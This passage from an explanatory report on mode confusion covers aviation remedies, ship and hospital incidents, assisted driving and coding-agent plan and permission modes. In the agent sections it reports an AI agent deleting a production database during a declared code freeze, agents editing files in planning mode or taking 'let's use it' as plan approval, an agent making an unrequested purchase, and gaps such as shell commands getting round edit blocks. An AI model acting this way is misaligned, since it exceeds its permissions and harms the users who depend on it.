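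Training can concentrate on the few situations that incident reports and simulator studies have shown to be troublesome. Barshi recommends teaching the reasons behind a system's rules so that operators can recognise when something is out of place, but he presents this as a fallback for when better design is not available. Fixing a confusing rule once avoids having to train every new pilot to cope with it for as long as the aircraft is in service.

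### Which remedies have the strongest evidence?

The ranking below gives most weight to controlled comparisons that measured pilots' errors or their detection of mode changes, and less to ratings, speed or expert opinion. It doesn't measure how much each remedy could achieve. Removing a confusing rule from the automation could prevent errors that a vibration alert only helps pilots notice, but few researchers have been able to test a whole new set of modes, and airlines have had little chance to use one.

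| Rank | Remedy | Best evidence | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Signals by touch | Participants detected more uncommanded changes and responded faster (Sklar and Sarter); a foot pedal reduced mode errors in text editing (Sellen and colleagues) | Simulated or simple tasks; noticing a change is not the same as understanding it |
| 2 | Teaching the automation's logic, together with annunciations that describe behaviour | Airline pilots performed better on a complete simulated flight (Feary and colleagues) | No group had the new annunciations alone |
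| 3 | Displays of the path and coming mode changes | A side view helped in some situations (Vakil); pilots rated a five-minute prediction highly (Etherington and colleagues) | Mixed results for the side view; no measure of mode errors for the prediction |
| 4 | Fewer or simpler modes | Some redesigns reduced confusion and errors (Mumaw); pilots entered route changes faster (Aviation Today) | The ten-pilot test measured speed and ease of use |
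| 5 | Brief highlighting of mode labels | Pilots still missed 30–40% of changes (Rosenkrans) | No comparison with unhighlighted labels |
| 6 | Call-outs | Recommendations from safety bodies | No measured effect, and Woods and Sarter doubt that they work |
| 7 | Exploration in place of recipes | Training managers' opinions and the evidence of inert knowledge | No comparison of the two methods |

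## Does mode confusion occur in cars, ships and hospitals?

The research on remedies mainly concerned airline pilots, who qualify on each type of aircraft and usually work in pairs. Sarter and Woods expected mode awareness to be a problem in other fields too. Accident investigations show that it was a problem on the bridges of at least two ships, for reasons similar to those in the cockpit. For hospitals and cars, the evidence comes from incident reports, small studies and surveys, which show that people get confused about modes but not how often.

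### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground on a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island while sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board. The weather was clear and nobody was hurt. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the officers thought they were about 17 miles away, in the shipping lane for Boston.

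The ship's autopilot followed a programmed route, using positions from a GPS receiver. About an hour after the ship left port, the cable to the GPS antenna came apart. The receiver automatically switched to dead reckoning, which estimates the current position from the last known one and the ship's speed and heading. The estimate did not correct for wind and current, so the ship drifted to the west-southwest while the map on the bridge showed it on its planned route. It drifted 17 miles in about 33 hours, or roughly half a mile an hour.

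This was an uncommanded mode change, and it left the officers wrongly believing that their positions still came from satellites. Several things on the bridge could have alerted them to the error.

| What could have revealed the change | Why it did not |
|---|---|
| The receiver's display | The letters "DR" (dead reckoning) and "SOL" (no satellite solution) were very small, and the receiver was in the chart room behind the main console |
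| The receiver's own alarm | It chirped for one second |
| An external alarm | The receiver had a connection for one, but the installer had not used it |
| The main console | It looked the same in both modes |
| The positions the officers plotted on a chart every hour | They came from the same receiver |
| The depth alarm | It was still on its harbour setting of 0 metres instead of the usual 3 |

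The console looked the same because two manufacturers had made different assumptions. Raytheon's receiver marked its data as invalid during dead reckoning but still identified itself as a GPS device. The autopilot, made by STN Atlas, did not check the validity mark, because its designers expected a failed GPS receiver to send blank fields or a position that stopped changing. An analyst looking for mode confusion would have had to model both machines, because the mismatch was between them.

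The autopilot had an alarm for bad position data, which sounded if the receiver's position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own dead-reckoning position. Once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, both calculations used the same speed and heading and gave almost identical results, so the alarm stayed silent. The crew had some reason to rely on the alarm, because earlier GPS faults had usually set it off and made the radar map jump about. The NTSB called this reliance a primary/backup inversion, a term from Wiener and the researcher Renwick Curry for operators relying on a backup warning instead of the indication it is meant to back up.

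The officers all understood "SOL" and "DR" and had seen them on earlier voyages. They probably did not know that the alarm could not detect this particular failure.

Loran-C, a radio navigation system independent of GPS, showed the correct position at the time of the grounding. The chief officer testified that he had compared the Loran-C and GPS positions at 17:00 and 18:00 that day and found them about a mile apart. His testimony is hard to reconcile with the fact that the ship was already far off its route, and the NTSB concluded that the officers had not been deliberately cross-checking.

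The view outside the ship did not change the officers' minds either. Shortly before 19:00, a radar target appeared when and where the chief officer expected the buoy at the entrance to the shipping lane. It was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles from the entrance, that marked a wreck. He could not see it in the glare of the setting sun and assumed it was the entrance buoy. On the next watch, lookouts reported red lights and then blue and white water ahead, but the second officer did nothing. He also told the captain that he had seen the next buoy when he had not. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track".

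An aircraft's movements usually alert its crew to a mode problem. The Royal Majesty's officers got no such warning because they tracked the ship's movements mainly on a map that depended on the faulty position.

The NTSB named overreliance on the automation first among the causes. Overreliance is a different failure from mode confusion, but both occurred here. The weak feedback explains how the false belief began, and overreliance helps explain why it lasted a day and a half. None of the ship's four navigating officers had previously served on a ship with an integrated bridge system, which combines navigation and control at one console. The second officer had three weeks of on-the-job training, with no classroom or simulator lessons, checklist or exam, which is much less formal training than airline pilots receive.

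### The collision of the USS John S. McCain

A ship's crew can also be wrong about which console is in control. This is a kind of mode confusion, because turning a console's wheel moves the rudders only when that console is in control. On 21 August 2017, the US Navy destroyer John S. McCain turned into the path of the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait. The collision killed ten sailors and injured 48. The NTSB examined the accident in *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019).

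The strait was busy, so the captain decided that one sailor should steer while another controlled the engines from the neighbouring "lee helm" console. According to an account of the investigation in Professional Mariner, the crew meant to move only the engine controls there. But at 05:20:39 the steering moved too, and its mode changed from "backup manual" to "computer-assisted manual". The rudders went from 3 degrees starboard to zero, and the ship began to turn to port. The helmsman's wheel no longer had any effect, so he thought the steering had failed.

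The NTSB found that the steering worked throughout, according to its findings as reprinted by PassageMaker. The crew then reduced speed, but the two throttles were not linked, and the lee helmsman slowed only the port engine. It dropped to 44 revolutions per minute while the starboard engine stayed at 87, which pushed the ship further to port. Nobody on the bridge was monitoring his response to the order, so the team did not notice the mismatch. The ships collided less than four minutes after the steering moved.

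A large red button on the bridge would have returned the steering to the helm, and the NTSB thought pressing it would probably have prevented the collision. Nobody pressed it, and Professional Mariner reports that the crew believed it sent control to a station at the stern. Paradies (2019), an accident-analysis consultant, adds that the officer of the deck thought the button put the steering into manual mode and believed it was already in that mode. The Interflug captain near Moscow made a similar mistake when he pushed the control column to disconnect the autopilot. Both crews had a simple way to recover but were wrong about what it was or what it did.

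The lee helm could take the steering without the helmsman's agreement because the system was in backup manual mode. The NTSB explains in *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* that this mode removed a safeguard against accidental transfers. A sailor might reasonably have expected a mode called "manual" to give the helmsman firmer control. According to Soule's blog post on the investigation, both sailors who handled the transfer said they had been transferring thrust, not steering, and it remained unclear which of them had transferred the steering.

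Here too, the controls gave weak feedback. The NTSB, quoted in Riviera's *Touchscreens pinpointed as the cause of the collision*, pointed out that an operator can feel a mechanical control move and see its position, but may miss that information on a touch screen. The inquiry into the Bangalore crash had similarly criticized thrust levers that stay still. In 2019 the Navy announced that it would replace the touch-screen controls on its destroyers with mechanical ones.

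The ship's written procedures did not explain how to transfer control between consoles, and Soule reports that sailors could qualify for the watch without showing they could make the transfer. Fatigue makes it harder to say how much the design contributed to the accident. The lee helmsman said he had not slept the night before, and the 14 people in the wheelhouse had averaged 4.9 hours of sleep.

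Both ships had people who could have noticed the problem. But the Royal Majesty's captain checked his officers' work against the same map they were using, and the extra sailor on the McCain was at a second console that could take over the steering. A second person helps most when they have independent information or a clear job of checking, and each additional set of controls gives the crew another thing to track.

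### Infusion pumps and syringe pumps

Hospital pumps, which deliver fluids and drugs to a patient at a set rate, can also change mode by themselves. When a nurse gives a single dose of a second drug, the pump often pauses the main infusion, delivers the second drug and then resumes the main infusion automatically. This is an uncommanded mode change, much like an autopilot levelling off at its target altitude.

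*How external and internal resources influence user action* found that some nurses did not know that the infusion pump option "SpaceLine" referred to a type of giving set, the tubing that carries fluid to the patient. The choice affects how the pump works, because blood or chemotherapy may need a different set and different settings, such as pressure sensitivity. In many places SpaceLine was the only option, so nurses could select it without understanding it and nothing went wrong, just as routine flights hid the gaps in pilots' knowledge. A nurse who moved to a ward with several kinds of giving set might discover the gap only by choosing the wrong one. The study suggested explaining the options more clearly, or removing the step from pumps that need only one type of set.

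*Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care*, an analysis of 200 incident reports, describes a health care provider who misunderstood the operating mode of an unfamiliar syringe pump, although the rates, the drugs and the reason for the treatment were all available. The analysis classed this as a failure at the second of Endsley's levels of situation awareness, understanding what is happening. If that is right, displaying the same information more prominently would not have helped. But the researchers inferred the provider's belief from a written report and did not test it. Incident reports also cannot show how common such errors are, because they cover only what staff notice and choose to report.

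These cases resemble the cockpit findings on poor mental models more than those on missed mode changes. The main difference is that staff may never connect a patient's deterioration with the mode of a pump, because a patient's condition may change slowly and for many other reasons.

### Drivers and assisted driving

Carmakers commonly describe driving automation using levels defined by SAE International, an engineering body. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver remains responsible and must watch the road. At Level 3, the car drives itself under certain conditions, and the driver must take over when the car requests it. *Raising Awareness for Confusion* (2025) notes that systems up to Level 3 are already on sale. A car may offer both levels as well as manual driving, so the driver has to know which mode is active and whether they must watch the road.

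Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025), in *Mind Over Matter*, observed 16 drivers on a public highway in a car that simulated Level 2 and Level 3 systems. The researchers used a "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a person secretly does what the participants believe the automation is doing. The drivers thought aloud and gave detailed interviews afterwards. With both interface designs that the researchers tried, drivers sometimes failed to act when they should have, took wrong actions or confused the modes.

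*Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?* (2025) describes the errors in more detail. Some drivers switched off Level 2 by accident, some were confused about the mode after disengaging Level 3, and some did not know which mode was active. Leaving Level 3 is a likely point of confusion because the driver has to know whether the car has returned to Level 2 or to manual driving. A driver who wrongly assumes Level 2 may expect the car to keep steering. Both studies used 16 drivers and the same method, and the two papers may describe the same drives, so they are best treated as one piece of evidence.

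Novakazi and colleagues traced many of the errors to preconceptions that drivers brought to the car, and argued that a better interface alone would not prevent them. This fits the cockpit research on mental models. But their comparison of two interfaces with 16 people can't show that display design matters little, since both designs may have had the same weakness. The sample is also too small to usefully estimate how often drivers are confused, and owners may make fewer mistakes after months with the same car.

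The rules also vary between makes of car. In some cars, lane centring, which keeps the car in the middle of its lane, stays on while the driver steers within the lane. This is called a cooperative design. Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2025), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, studied what owners expect to happen when they steer. At the time, Ford and Nissan systems had a cooperative design, while those of Tesla and General Motors did not. Suppose a driver who is used to a Ford borrows a Tesla and steers around a pothole. The driver then relaxes, expecting lane centring still to be on, but the steering has switched it off. A correct mental model of one car therefore leads to a mode error in the other. An ordinary driving licence covers both cars, and drivers need nothing like a pilot's type rating.

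Some drivers do not know whether they use driver assistance. In *I don't know if I use it*, Mohammad, Calvert and Hagenzieker (2025) analysed a survey of 838 drivers to find out what predicted who would say they didn't know. These drivers are unlikely to be keeping track of whether the system is engaged, but their answer is only indirect evidence of mode confusion, because a driver may recognise a dashboard light without knowing the feature's name.

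Research on driving also uses the term more loosely. *Do I have it?*, a study of whether drivers know which assistance systems their cars have, defines mode confusion as a mismatch between what drivers think the automation can do and what it can do. Under that definition, a driver who knows that lane centring is on but wrongly expects it to handle a sharp bend is confused about the mode. Cockpit researchers would say the driver has misjudged the system's abilities. A clearer mode indicator would not help, because the driver already knows the mode.

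Drivers usually receive little or no formal training in these systems, and their mistakes develop much faster than the Royal Majesty's. A driver can see at once that the car is leaving its lane but may have very little time to work out why, because at 70 miles per hour the car covers about 100 feet every second.

Drivers also have no second crew member to call out a mode change. A passenger may not know what the dashboard symbols mean and has no duty to watch them. *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems*, a UK evidence review of Level 2 systems, recommends clearer interfaces, feedback through more than one sense, better driver education and systems that monitor the driver. Driver monitoring can partly replace a colleague by detecting inattention, but it would not detect a driver who is watching the road closely with both hands on the wheel and wrongly believes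 that the car is steering.

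## Do agents built on language models have modes?

A car's lane centring is either on or off, even if the driver is wrong about which. An AI agent is harder to describe because it combines a language model with a harness, the ordinary software around the model, and either part can change how the agent responds. The model takes in text and produces text, and cannot open a file or run a command by itself. The harness sends it the user's request, along with instructions and a list of tools. If the model's output includes a request to use a tool, the harness checks whether the request is allowed and, if it is, runs the tool and sends the result back to the model with the earlier text. This repeats until the model answers without requesting a tool.

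The harness may check a request in several ways before it runs a tool. The AI company Anthropic lists six checks, in order, for its coding agent, Claude Code. The harness looks at any scripts the user has added, then at rules that forbid the action, rules that require approval for it, the current permission mode, and rules that allow it. If none of these determines whether the tool can run, the harness passes the request to the program that hosts the agent, which can ask the user.

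### Three things called a mode

Some modes are limits that the harness enforces. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the harness asks the user before most edits and commands. In its "accept edits" mode, the harness lets the agent change files in the working folder without asking. The model may request the same edit in both modes, but the edit does not happen if the harness refuses it.

Other modes are instructions in the text given to the model. The harness or the user tells the model, for example, to plan and not to edit. This makes an edit less likely, but if the model requests one anyway, the instruction doesn't stop the harness from carrying it out. A user can set up such a mode without realising that the instruction alone can't enforce it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, describe how a Replit coding agent deleted a founder's production database in July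 2025, during a declared freeze on all changes and despite repeated instructions. If the freeze consisted only of those instructions, as their account suggests, the founder was relying on a freeze that no part of the system enforced.

People also say an agent has slipped into a different mode when its behaviour shifts without a declared change. On the support forum of Cursor, another coding agent, a reply in the thread *Opus 4.6 writing code in plan mode* says that a long earlier conversation makes the model more likely to drift from planning into doing the work. Wang and colleagues describe a similar category, accumulated behavioural drift. Over three weeks, people talked a Claude-based vending agent into giving items away and setting prices to zero, until the venture went broke.

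### What was behind Claude Code's plan mode?

A user often can't tell from the screen whether a mode limits what an agent can do or only gives it instructions. Plan mode in Claude Code is supposed to let the agent investigate and propose changes without making them. The programmer Armin Ronacher, who used Claude Code but not this mode, had assumed that it made the editing tools read-only. He examined the software and reported in *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* (2025) that the harness instead added a fairly short, fixed prompt to the model's input, followed by reminders during the session. The prompt included a notice that plan mode was active, an instruction not to edit anything except a plan file, and suggested stages for the work, from understanding the request to writing the final plan.

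The editing tools stayed available, and the agent apparently used one to write the plan file. Ronacher could find no other enforcement. The agent could also enter plan mode by itself, with the same effect as the user pressing the key for it. Ronacher concluded that, apart from the approval screen at the end, a user could get much the same behaviour by typing similar instructions.

Ronacher's account is one programmer's reading of one version of Claude Code. He normally ran it with all permissions granted, which may have affected what he saw. Anthropic has since changed the harness more than once. The release notes *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.136*, which claudekit dates to 8 May 2026, list a fix for a bug where plan mode did not block file writes if the user had a rule allowing edits, so by then the harness was evidently meant to block them.

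Whether the agent can edit files before the user approves its plan now depends on how the user runs it. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, edits stay blocked until approval, except in terminal sessions where "bypass permissions", a mode that removes nearly all the checks, is available. The treatment of shell commands, which can also change files, varies too.

| Terminal session in plan mode | An edit to the user's files before approval | A shell command |
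|---|---|---|
| Bypass permissions is available | Not blocked | Runs with almost no checks |
| Auto mode is available and reviews commands during planning (the default) | Blocked | A second model allows or blocks it, with a few exceptions |
| Auto mode is unavailable, or the user has turned off this review | Blocked | The user must approve it unless it is on a read-only list |

Programs that host Claude Code add further variation, because during planning the harness passes an edit to the host program, which decides what to do with it. Untether, an app for controlling the agent from a phone, approves the edit. Schram (2026) therefore tells its users in *Plan mode* that with version 2.1.285 only the instructions keep the agent from editing, unless they turn on a setting that makes edits wait for approval. Ronacher's description is out of date for an ordinary terminal session but still mostly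 accurate for Untether. According to xAI's *Plan mode*, the company's coding agent rejects edits to anything but the plan file until the user approves the plan.

An analyst can apply Rushby's method for autopilots to this part of the system. Suppose the user's mental model has one rule, that the agent cannot edit files in plan mode. The analyst's description of the harness needs two variables, the current permission mode and whether bypass permissions is available. If the user starts a session with an option that makes bypass permissions available without switching it on, and then selects plan mode, they expect the harness to block edits, but it doesn't.

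Joshi and colleagues called this kind of dependence a hidden mode. Anthropic's documented status bar label, "plan mode on", does not distinguish the two cases. Someone who typed the option may know its effect, but an organisation's settings can also make bypass permissions available without it. The fault that Anthropic fixed in May also depended on two variables, the permission mode and a rule allowing edits, so a search of their combinations would have found it.

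### The case for applying the concept

A mode is a setting that changes how a system responds to the same input, and Claude Code's permission modes fit this definition. If a user types "fix the failing test" in Manual mode, the agent asks for permission before it changes a file. In "accept edits" mode, it changes the file immediately, and in plan mode, it should return a proposal. The user has to know which mode is on to predict what the agent will do.

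Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe one imagined agent at five levels of autonomy. Its model, tools and computer stay the same, as does the user's request for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI. Only the user's role changes. At the first level, the user does the research and the agent suggests search terms. At the second, the user and agent share a plan, and the user can take over any of the agent's tasks. At the third, the agent does most of the work, and the user can comment or pause it but may have no way to take control. At the fourth, the user only approves actions, and at the fifth, the user only observes.

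Feng and colleagues conclude that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. Their example illustrates this but is not an experiment, and it doesn't show that users confuse levels of autonomy. Users need to keep track of the level only when a product offers several and can switch between them.

Claude Code has modes, and one of its controls can cause the same kind of mode error as the text editors that gave the error its name. In the terminal, pressing Shift+Tab switches to the next permission mode, so a user can press it to leave plan mode. But if the agent has finished its plan and is asking for approval, the same keys approve the plan and the agent starts editing. A user who wants to leave plan mode at that point has to press Esc first.

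The harness can also change mode without a direct request. Both Ronacher and xAI describe agents that can enter plan mode by themselves. If a program built on Claude Code switches the session to a model that does not support auto mode, the session drops to Manual mode and stays there after the program switches the model back, unless the program selects auto mode again. Bugs can have a similar effect. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.246 Major Updates* (2026) lists one that resumed some planning sessions outside plan mode.

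Untether has something like an armed mode. When the user approves a plan, the agent leaves plan mode, and the app switches it back when the agent's reply ends. If the approved work has started background agents, the switch back waits until they finish or have been inactive for some time, 30 minutes by default. Until then, the agent acts on anything the user sends without a new plan, and the reply begins with a warning. To predict how the agent will treat the next message, the user needs to know which mode is active, which one is waiting, and what will bring it back, just as a pilot does with an autopilot.

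Wang and colleagues studied 695 incidents and argue that what a person can know, see, stop and undo depends on how an organisation or user has set up the agent as well as on the model, so the same model can fail differently on the same task. But they compared incidents from many products, sorted into low and high autonomy, and did not run one agent in two settings. Their evidence therefore suggests that the setting matters, but it does not measure how much or show how often users were wrong about the setting.

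### Does a prompted mode determine anything?

An instruction changes how likely the model is to request an edit but does not determine whether an edit happens. If an autopilot in altitude hold leaves its altitude for no reason, engineers look for a malfunction, but an agent in a prompted planning mode may occasionally make an edit while every component works as designed. In the thread *Plan mode triggers code changes*, Cursor's support replied that planning mode sometimes ignores its limits and called this a known issue.

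A state machine can allow for this by listing two possible results for the same event, such as a plan or an edit after a request in plan mode. But a search of such a description will find that the agent can break the instruction in every prompted mode, whether it does so once a week or once in ten thousand sessions. Adding probabilities would help only if they were stable, and Cursor's support says the model is more likely to lose the instruction in a long chat and advises users to start a new one. The state-machine method is therefore of little use for the model's side of a prompted mode.

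The objection is weaker against the concept of mode confusion, which includes false beliefs about what a mode does. Ronacher, for example, wrongly assumed that plan mode made the tools read-only. A user who makes the same assumption may leave the agent unattended when it could still change files. Users can correct this belief by learning that the restriction is only an instruction, even if they don't know how often the instruction fails.

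The harness may leave plan mode while the model, working from earlier text, behaves as though it were still planning, a problem with no close parallel in a pilot's use of an autopilot. Conductor, an app that runs Claude Code, listed a fix for such a case in *Improved Plan Mode* (2025). A status label can then show the harness's mode correctly and still mislead the user about what the agent will do. The Royal Majesty had a similar mismatch between its GPS receiver and its autopilot, but both devices followed fixed rules that an analyst could have written down.

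### Can anyone list an agent's states?

The state-machine method needs a list of states, which nobody can write for the model because its response depends on the whole text of the conversation, and almost every conversation is different. Yang (2026), in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, proposes an agent design that separates the agent's state into the model's parameters, its prompts, its memory and its externally enforced permissions. The paper reports no working system, but the separation is useful because an analyst can list the permissions even without being able to list the effects of the prompts and memory.

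Even the permissions change quickly. The change log from Anthropic (2026) has entries for seven dates between 30 October and 10 November. They include a setting that makes the file tools refuse to write outside the working folders in every mode, and another that turns questions to the user into refusals. A list of Claude Code's states may therefore be accurate for only a few days, whereas airline cockpits change much more slowly.

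This makes the analysis laborious but not impossible. Rushby left out most of the autopilot and still found a real error, and the plan mode example above needed only two variables. A developer could run the same search before each release. The frequent changes are probably a bigger problem for users, who may still be following a rule they learned correctly from an earlier version. The definition of a mode also doesn't require a complete list of states. The viewer with the universal remote was confused about its mode whether or not anyone had written down its states.

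### Surprises that come from the request

Many surprises have little to do with a setting. In a case that Wang and colleagues include, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, to find cheap eggs nearby. It bought a dozen for about $31 and charged the journalist's card. Even knowing the active mode, the journalist could not have predicted that the agent would treat "find" as "buy". A state machine has the same limitation, because it takes the input as given. Pressing a button is one event, but a sentence can mean several things, so the user also has to predict how the agent will interpret it.

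The setting still affects what happens when an agent misreads a request. If the harness requires approval for every purchase, the agent has to ask before it charges the user. Mode theory explains some of the consequences of the misreading but not its cause, and a clearer mode label would not have changed how the agent read the request. Sarter and Woods described a related problem in pilots who expected the automation to work out their intentions, although an autopilot does not interpret sentences.

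Wang and colleagues make the comparison with aviation themselves, citing the research on mode error and automation surprise as describing the conditions under which the failures in their collection go unnoticed. But they note that this research concerned trained operators of automation with fixed functions, while the users of agents are ordinary people who delegate open-ended tasks in everyday language. They also note that the earlier work dealt with a display that someone can read again, rather than an action already taken on a person's files or accounts.

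They are right that open-ended tasks make the model's responses hard to list, but they overstate the other contrasts. Norman found mode errors among users of text editors, and drivers of assisted cars have little or no special training. The cockpit research also covered actions that nobody could undo, including the descent at Bangalore. Lack of training is a reason to expect more mode confusion among users of agents, so it doesn't justify dropping the concept.

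### Which of these modes the cockpit theory fits

The theory fits the limits that the harness enforces. These limits are definite states that determine what happens to a request. They can change without a command, and users can be wrong about them. An analyst can also compare the harness with a user's mental model and find the mismatches before release.

Auto mode is a difficult case. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that an automated check would replace the user's approval of each action by default on the Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. A second model judges the actions, and the harness blocks those it rejects. A user who knows that auto mode is on therefore knows that the second model is judging the actions, but not which ones it will reject. Anthropic also notes that auto mode nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying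 questions, so the label "auto mode" covers both an enforced limit and an influence on the model's behaviour. A state machine can describe the switch into auto mode and what happens after a rejection, but measuring how well the second model judges actions requires testing.

The theory of mode confusion applies to the mistakes users make about prompted modes, such as forgetting that they selected one, missing a change, or mistaking an instruction for an enforced limit. It does not predict whether the model will follow the instruction, which is a question of reliability. A user who knows that plan mode is only a prompt can still be surprised when the model makes an edit.

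Undeclared shifts in an agent's behaviour don't fit the concept of a mode well. The system doesn't record them, so until the behaviour changes there is no state for a display to show or for the user to be right or wrong about. Calling such a shift a mode also risks the circularity that critics found in "loss of mode awareness", because the agent's editing would be both the evidence for the mode and the thing the mode is meant to explain. Cursor attributes drift to the length of the earlier conversation, which is a more useful explanation because researchers can measure that length separately and could test whether edits become more common as it grows.

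## Why do users misjudge a coding agent's planning or approval mode?

Most major coding agents now have a planning mode as well as approval settings, which determine when the agent must ask permission for an action. Companies use similar names for different limits, and the approval setting often still applies in planning mode. A user can therefore know that planning mode is on and still be wrong about what the agent can change.

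### How the main agents' modes work

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has separate sandbox and approval settings, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The sandbox mode limits where Codex can write files and whether it can use the network, and the operating system enforces those limits on a user's own computer. The approval policy sets when Codex must stop and ask. In the standard combination, called Auto, Codex edits files and runs commands in the working folder without asking, but needs approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network.

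Planning is a third setting in Codex. OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI* lists "/plan", which asks for a plan before work starts, separately from "/permissions", which changes what Codex can do without asking. OpenAI tells users who want to plan without making changes to switch to read-only through "/permissions". Vaughan (2026) reports in an April blog post, *Plan Mode Mechanics*, that only instructions in the prompt stop Codex from changing files in plan mode. If that is still true, typing "/plan" in the Auto combination tells Codex not to edit files but leaves it able to.

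Even "read-only" has two meanings in Codex, depending on the approval policy. If the policy lets Codex ask for permission, Codex can still edit a file once the user agrees. If the policy is never to ask, Codex can only read.

Claude Code puts planning and approval in a single list of modes, so selecting plan mode normally replaces Manual or auto mode. When the user approves a plan, the session switches to another mode based on their choice in the approval menu. According to Anthropic, the user can choose to check each edit by hand or let the agent continue with fewer checks. The second option usually starts auto mode, but it accepts edits automatically if auto mode is unavailable, and it switches to bypass permissions if the user started the session with that enabled. A user who always picks it out of habit may therefore grant different permissions in different sessions.

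Cursor's own comparison of its four modes lists Ask mode as read-only, while Plan mode can edit files after the user approves the plan. Replit has a Plan toggle, and its *Plan vs. Build Mode* describes planning as read-only. Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode* gives the most detailed limits. It covers CoCo Desktop, an agent that also works with databases.

| Agent | Limit on changes during planning | How planning starts | How planning ends |
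|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The harness blocks edits, except in terminal sessions where bypass permissions is available | Shift+Tab or "/plan"; the agent can also start it | The user approves the plan or changes mode |
| Codex | An instruction, according to Vaughan; the sandbox is a separate setting | "/plan", or Shift+Tab according to Vaughan | Shift+Tab, according to Vaughan |
| Cursor | Edits to Markdown (formatted text) files only, according to a staff reply | Shift+Tab or a menu; Cursor may suggest it | The user clicks "Build" or changes mode |
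| Replit | No changes to code or files | The Plan toggle | The user approves the plan or turns the toggle off |
| CoCo Desktop | Read-only for files, shell commands and database queries | Shift+Tab or a menu; the agent can propose it | The user clicks "Build", changes mode or accepts the agent's proposal |

GitHub (2026) and Google's *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* describe the same Shift+Tab control for their command-line agents. Users of Google's agent can also start planning by asking it to start a plan.

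The shared key works differently in different agents. In CoCo Desktop it switches between two modes, so pressing it twice returns the user to where they started. In Claude Code it moves through a list of modes. If a user goes from Manual to plan mode and presses the key again, they enter auto mode if it is available, or bypass permissions if the session allows it, rather than returning to Manual. Drivers who switch between a Ford and a Tesla have a similar problem.

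Some of Claude Code's mode names are also misleading.

- "Accept edits" lets the agent run common file commands in the working folder without asking, including the command that deletes files.
- "Don't ask" sounds like permission to go ahead. In fact the harness denies almost every action that would otherwise need the user's approval. The status bar marks this mode with the same forward arrows as auto mode and bypass permissions.
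- "Default" is the name of Manual mode in the settings files, although recent versions normally start in auto mode.

### What xAI's plan mode blocks

xAI describes a planning mode that is stricter than an instruction and looser than "read-only". The harness's block on editing anything but the plan file applies to the agent's editing tools, and it holds even if the user had earlier selected "always-approve", a setting that lets the agent act without asking.

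However, plan mode does not restrict shell commands. An agent can write to a file by running a command and redirecting its output there, and only the approval setting determines whether that command needs permission. The same is true of MCP tools, which connect the agent to outside services. Plan mode also does not restrict edits by sub-agents, which are helper agents that the main agent starts and that inherit the approval setting. When planning ends, the earlier setting applies again.

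The table shows what happens under two approval settings. A cross marks each result that users would predict incorrectly if they took "plan" to mean "read-only".

| Action | Normal was on before planning | Always-approve was on before planning |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses an editing tool on a project file | Rejected | Rejected |
| The agent writes to a project file with a shell command | Possible under the normal approval rules ✗ | Happens without approval ✗ |
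| The agent changes something in a connected service | Possible under the normal approval rules ✗ | Happens without approval ✗ |
| A sub-agent edits a project file | Possible under the normal approval rules ✗ | Happens without approval ✗ |
| The user quits the plan, and the agent edits a file on the next request | Possible under the normal approval rules | Happens without approval ✗ |

The user would be wrong in seven of the ten cells. The errors in the "normal" column are less serious, since the user may get a chance to refuse. The last cross needs explaining, because users don't expect a planning restriction to outlast the plan. Plan mode overrides always-approve only for the editing tools, but someone who thinks of plan mode as a read-only setting may suppose that it replaced always-approve.

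The status label reads "plan" during planning, and the always-approve label apparently returns only afterwards. So when it matters, users can't see the setting that decides whether shell commands need permission. Joshi and colleagues found the same kind of hidden mode in a flight guidance system.

A user's first test of plan mode would probably reinforce the wrong belief. If they ask the agent to edit a file, the harness will reject the edit, and they may reasonably conclude that the agent can't change anything in that mode.

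When a task looks ambiguous, xAI's agent may enter plan mode without asking. Plan mode adds a restriction, but a user who leaves it with Shift+Tab could end up with fewer checks than before the switch, because the modes after Plan in xAI's list are Auto, where available, and Always-approve.

### Four kinds of failure

Users have reported many planning failures on Cursor's support forum. Their reports show what can go wrong, but not how often, because people visit a support forum when they have a problem. Sorting the failures by cause is helpful, although one incident may have several causes.

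The simplest cause is that the user misunderstands the mode, as Ronacher did with Claude Code's plan mode. In *Plan mode executes on ambiguous phrasing*, a report about Cursor, Baumgarten was surprised that the agent could edit files in plan mode at all. A user can make this mistake for months without consequences if the agent follows its instructions, much as pilots flew for years without learning how the autothrottle behaved.

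Sometimes the user understands the mode correctly, but the agent doesn't keep to it. In *Better access management when agent in different mode*, Bhatt reports that tests of Cursor showed it was possible to "convince" the agent to write files while planning. Bhatt asked Cursor to make other files read-only during planning instead of relying on instructions to the model. A staff member replied that plan mode now edits only Markdown files. The mode is still not read-only, and projects often keep their documentation and standing instructions for agents in Markdown.

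An ambiguous phrase can also pass for approval. Baumgarten was discussing a section heading for a plan and wrote "let's use it", meaning that the agent should add the heading. The agent took this as approval of the whole plan and carried it out, changing files. A cockpit button can also have different effects in different modes, but fixed rules determine which effect it has, whereas here whether planning was over depended on how the model interpreted a sentence.

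Finally, the mode may change without a request from the user. Cursor's staff asked Baumgarten about a setting that lists the mode changes the agent may make without approval, and explained that the agent should not leave plan mode by itself unless the user had listed that change. Baumgarten answered that the switch had been automatic. The staff could not reproduce the fault but later wrote that an update had fixed it.

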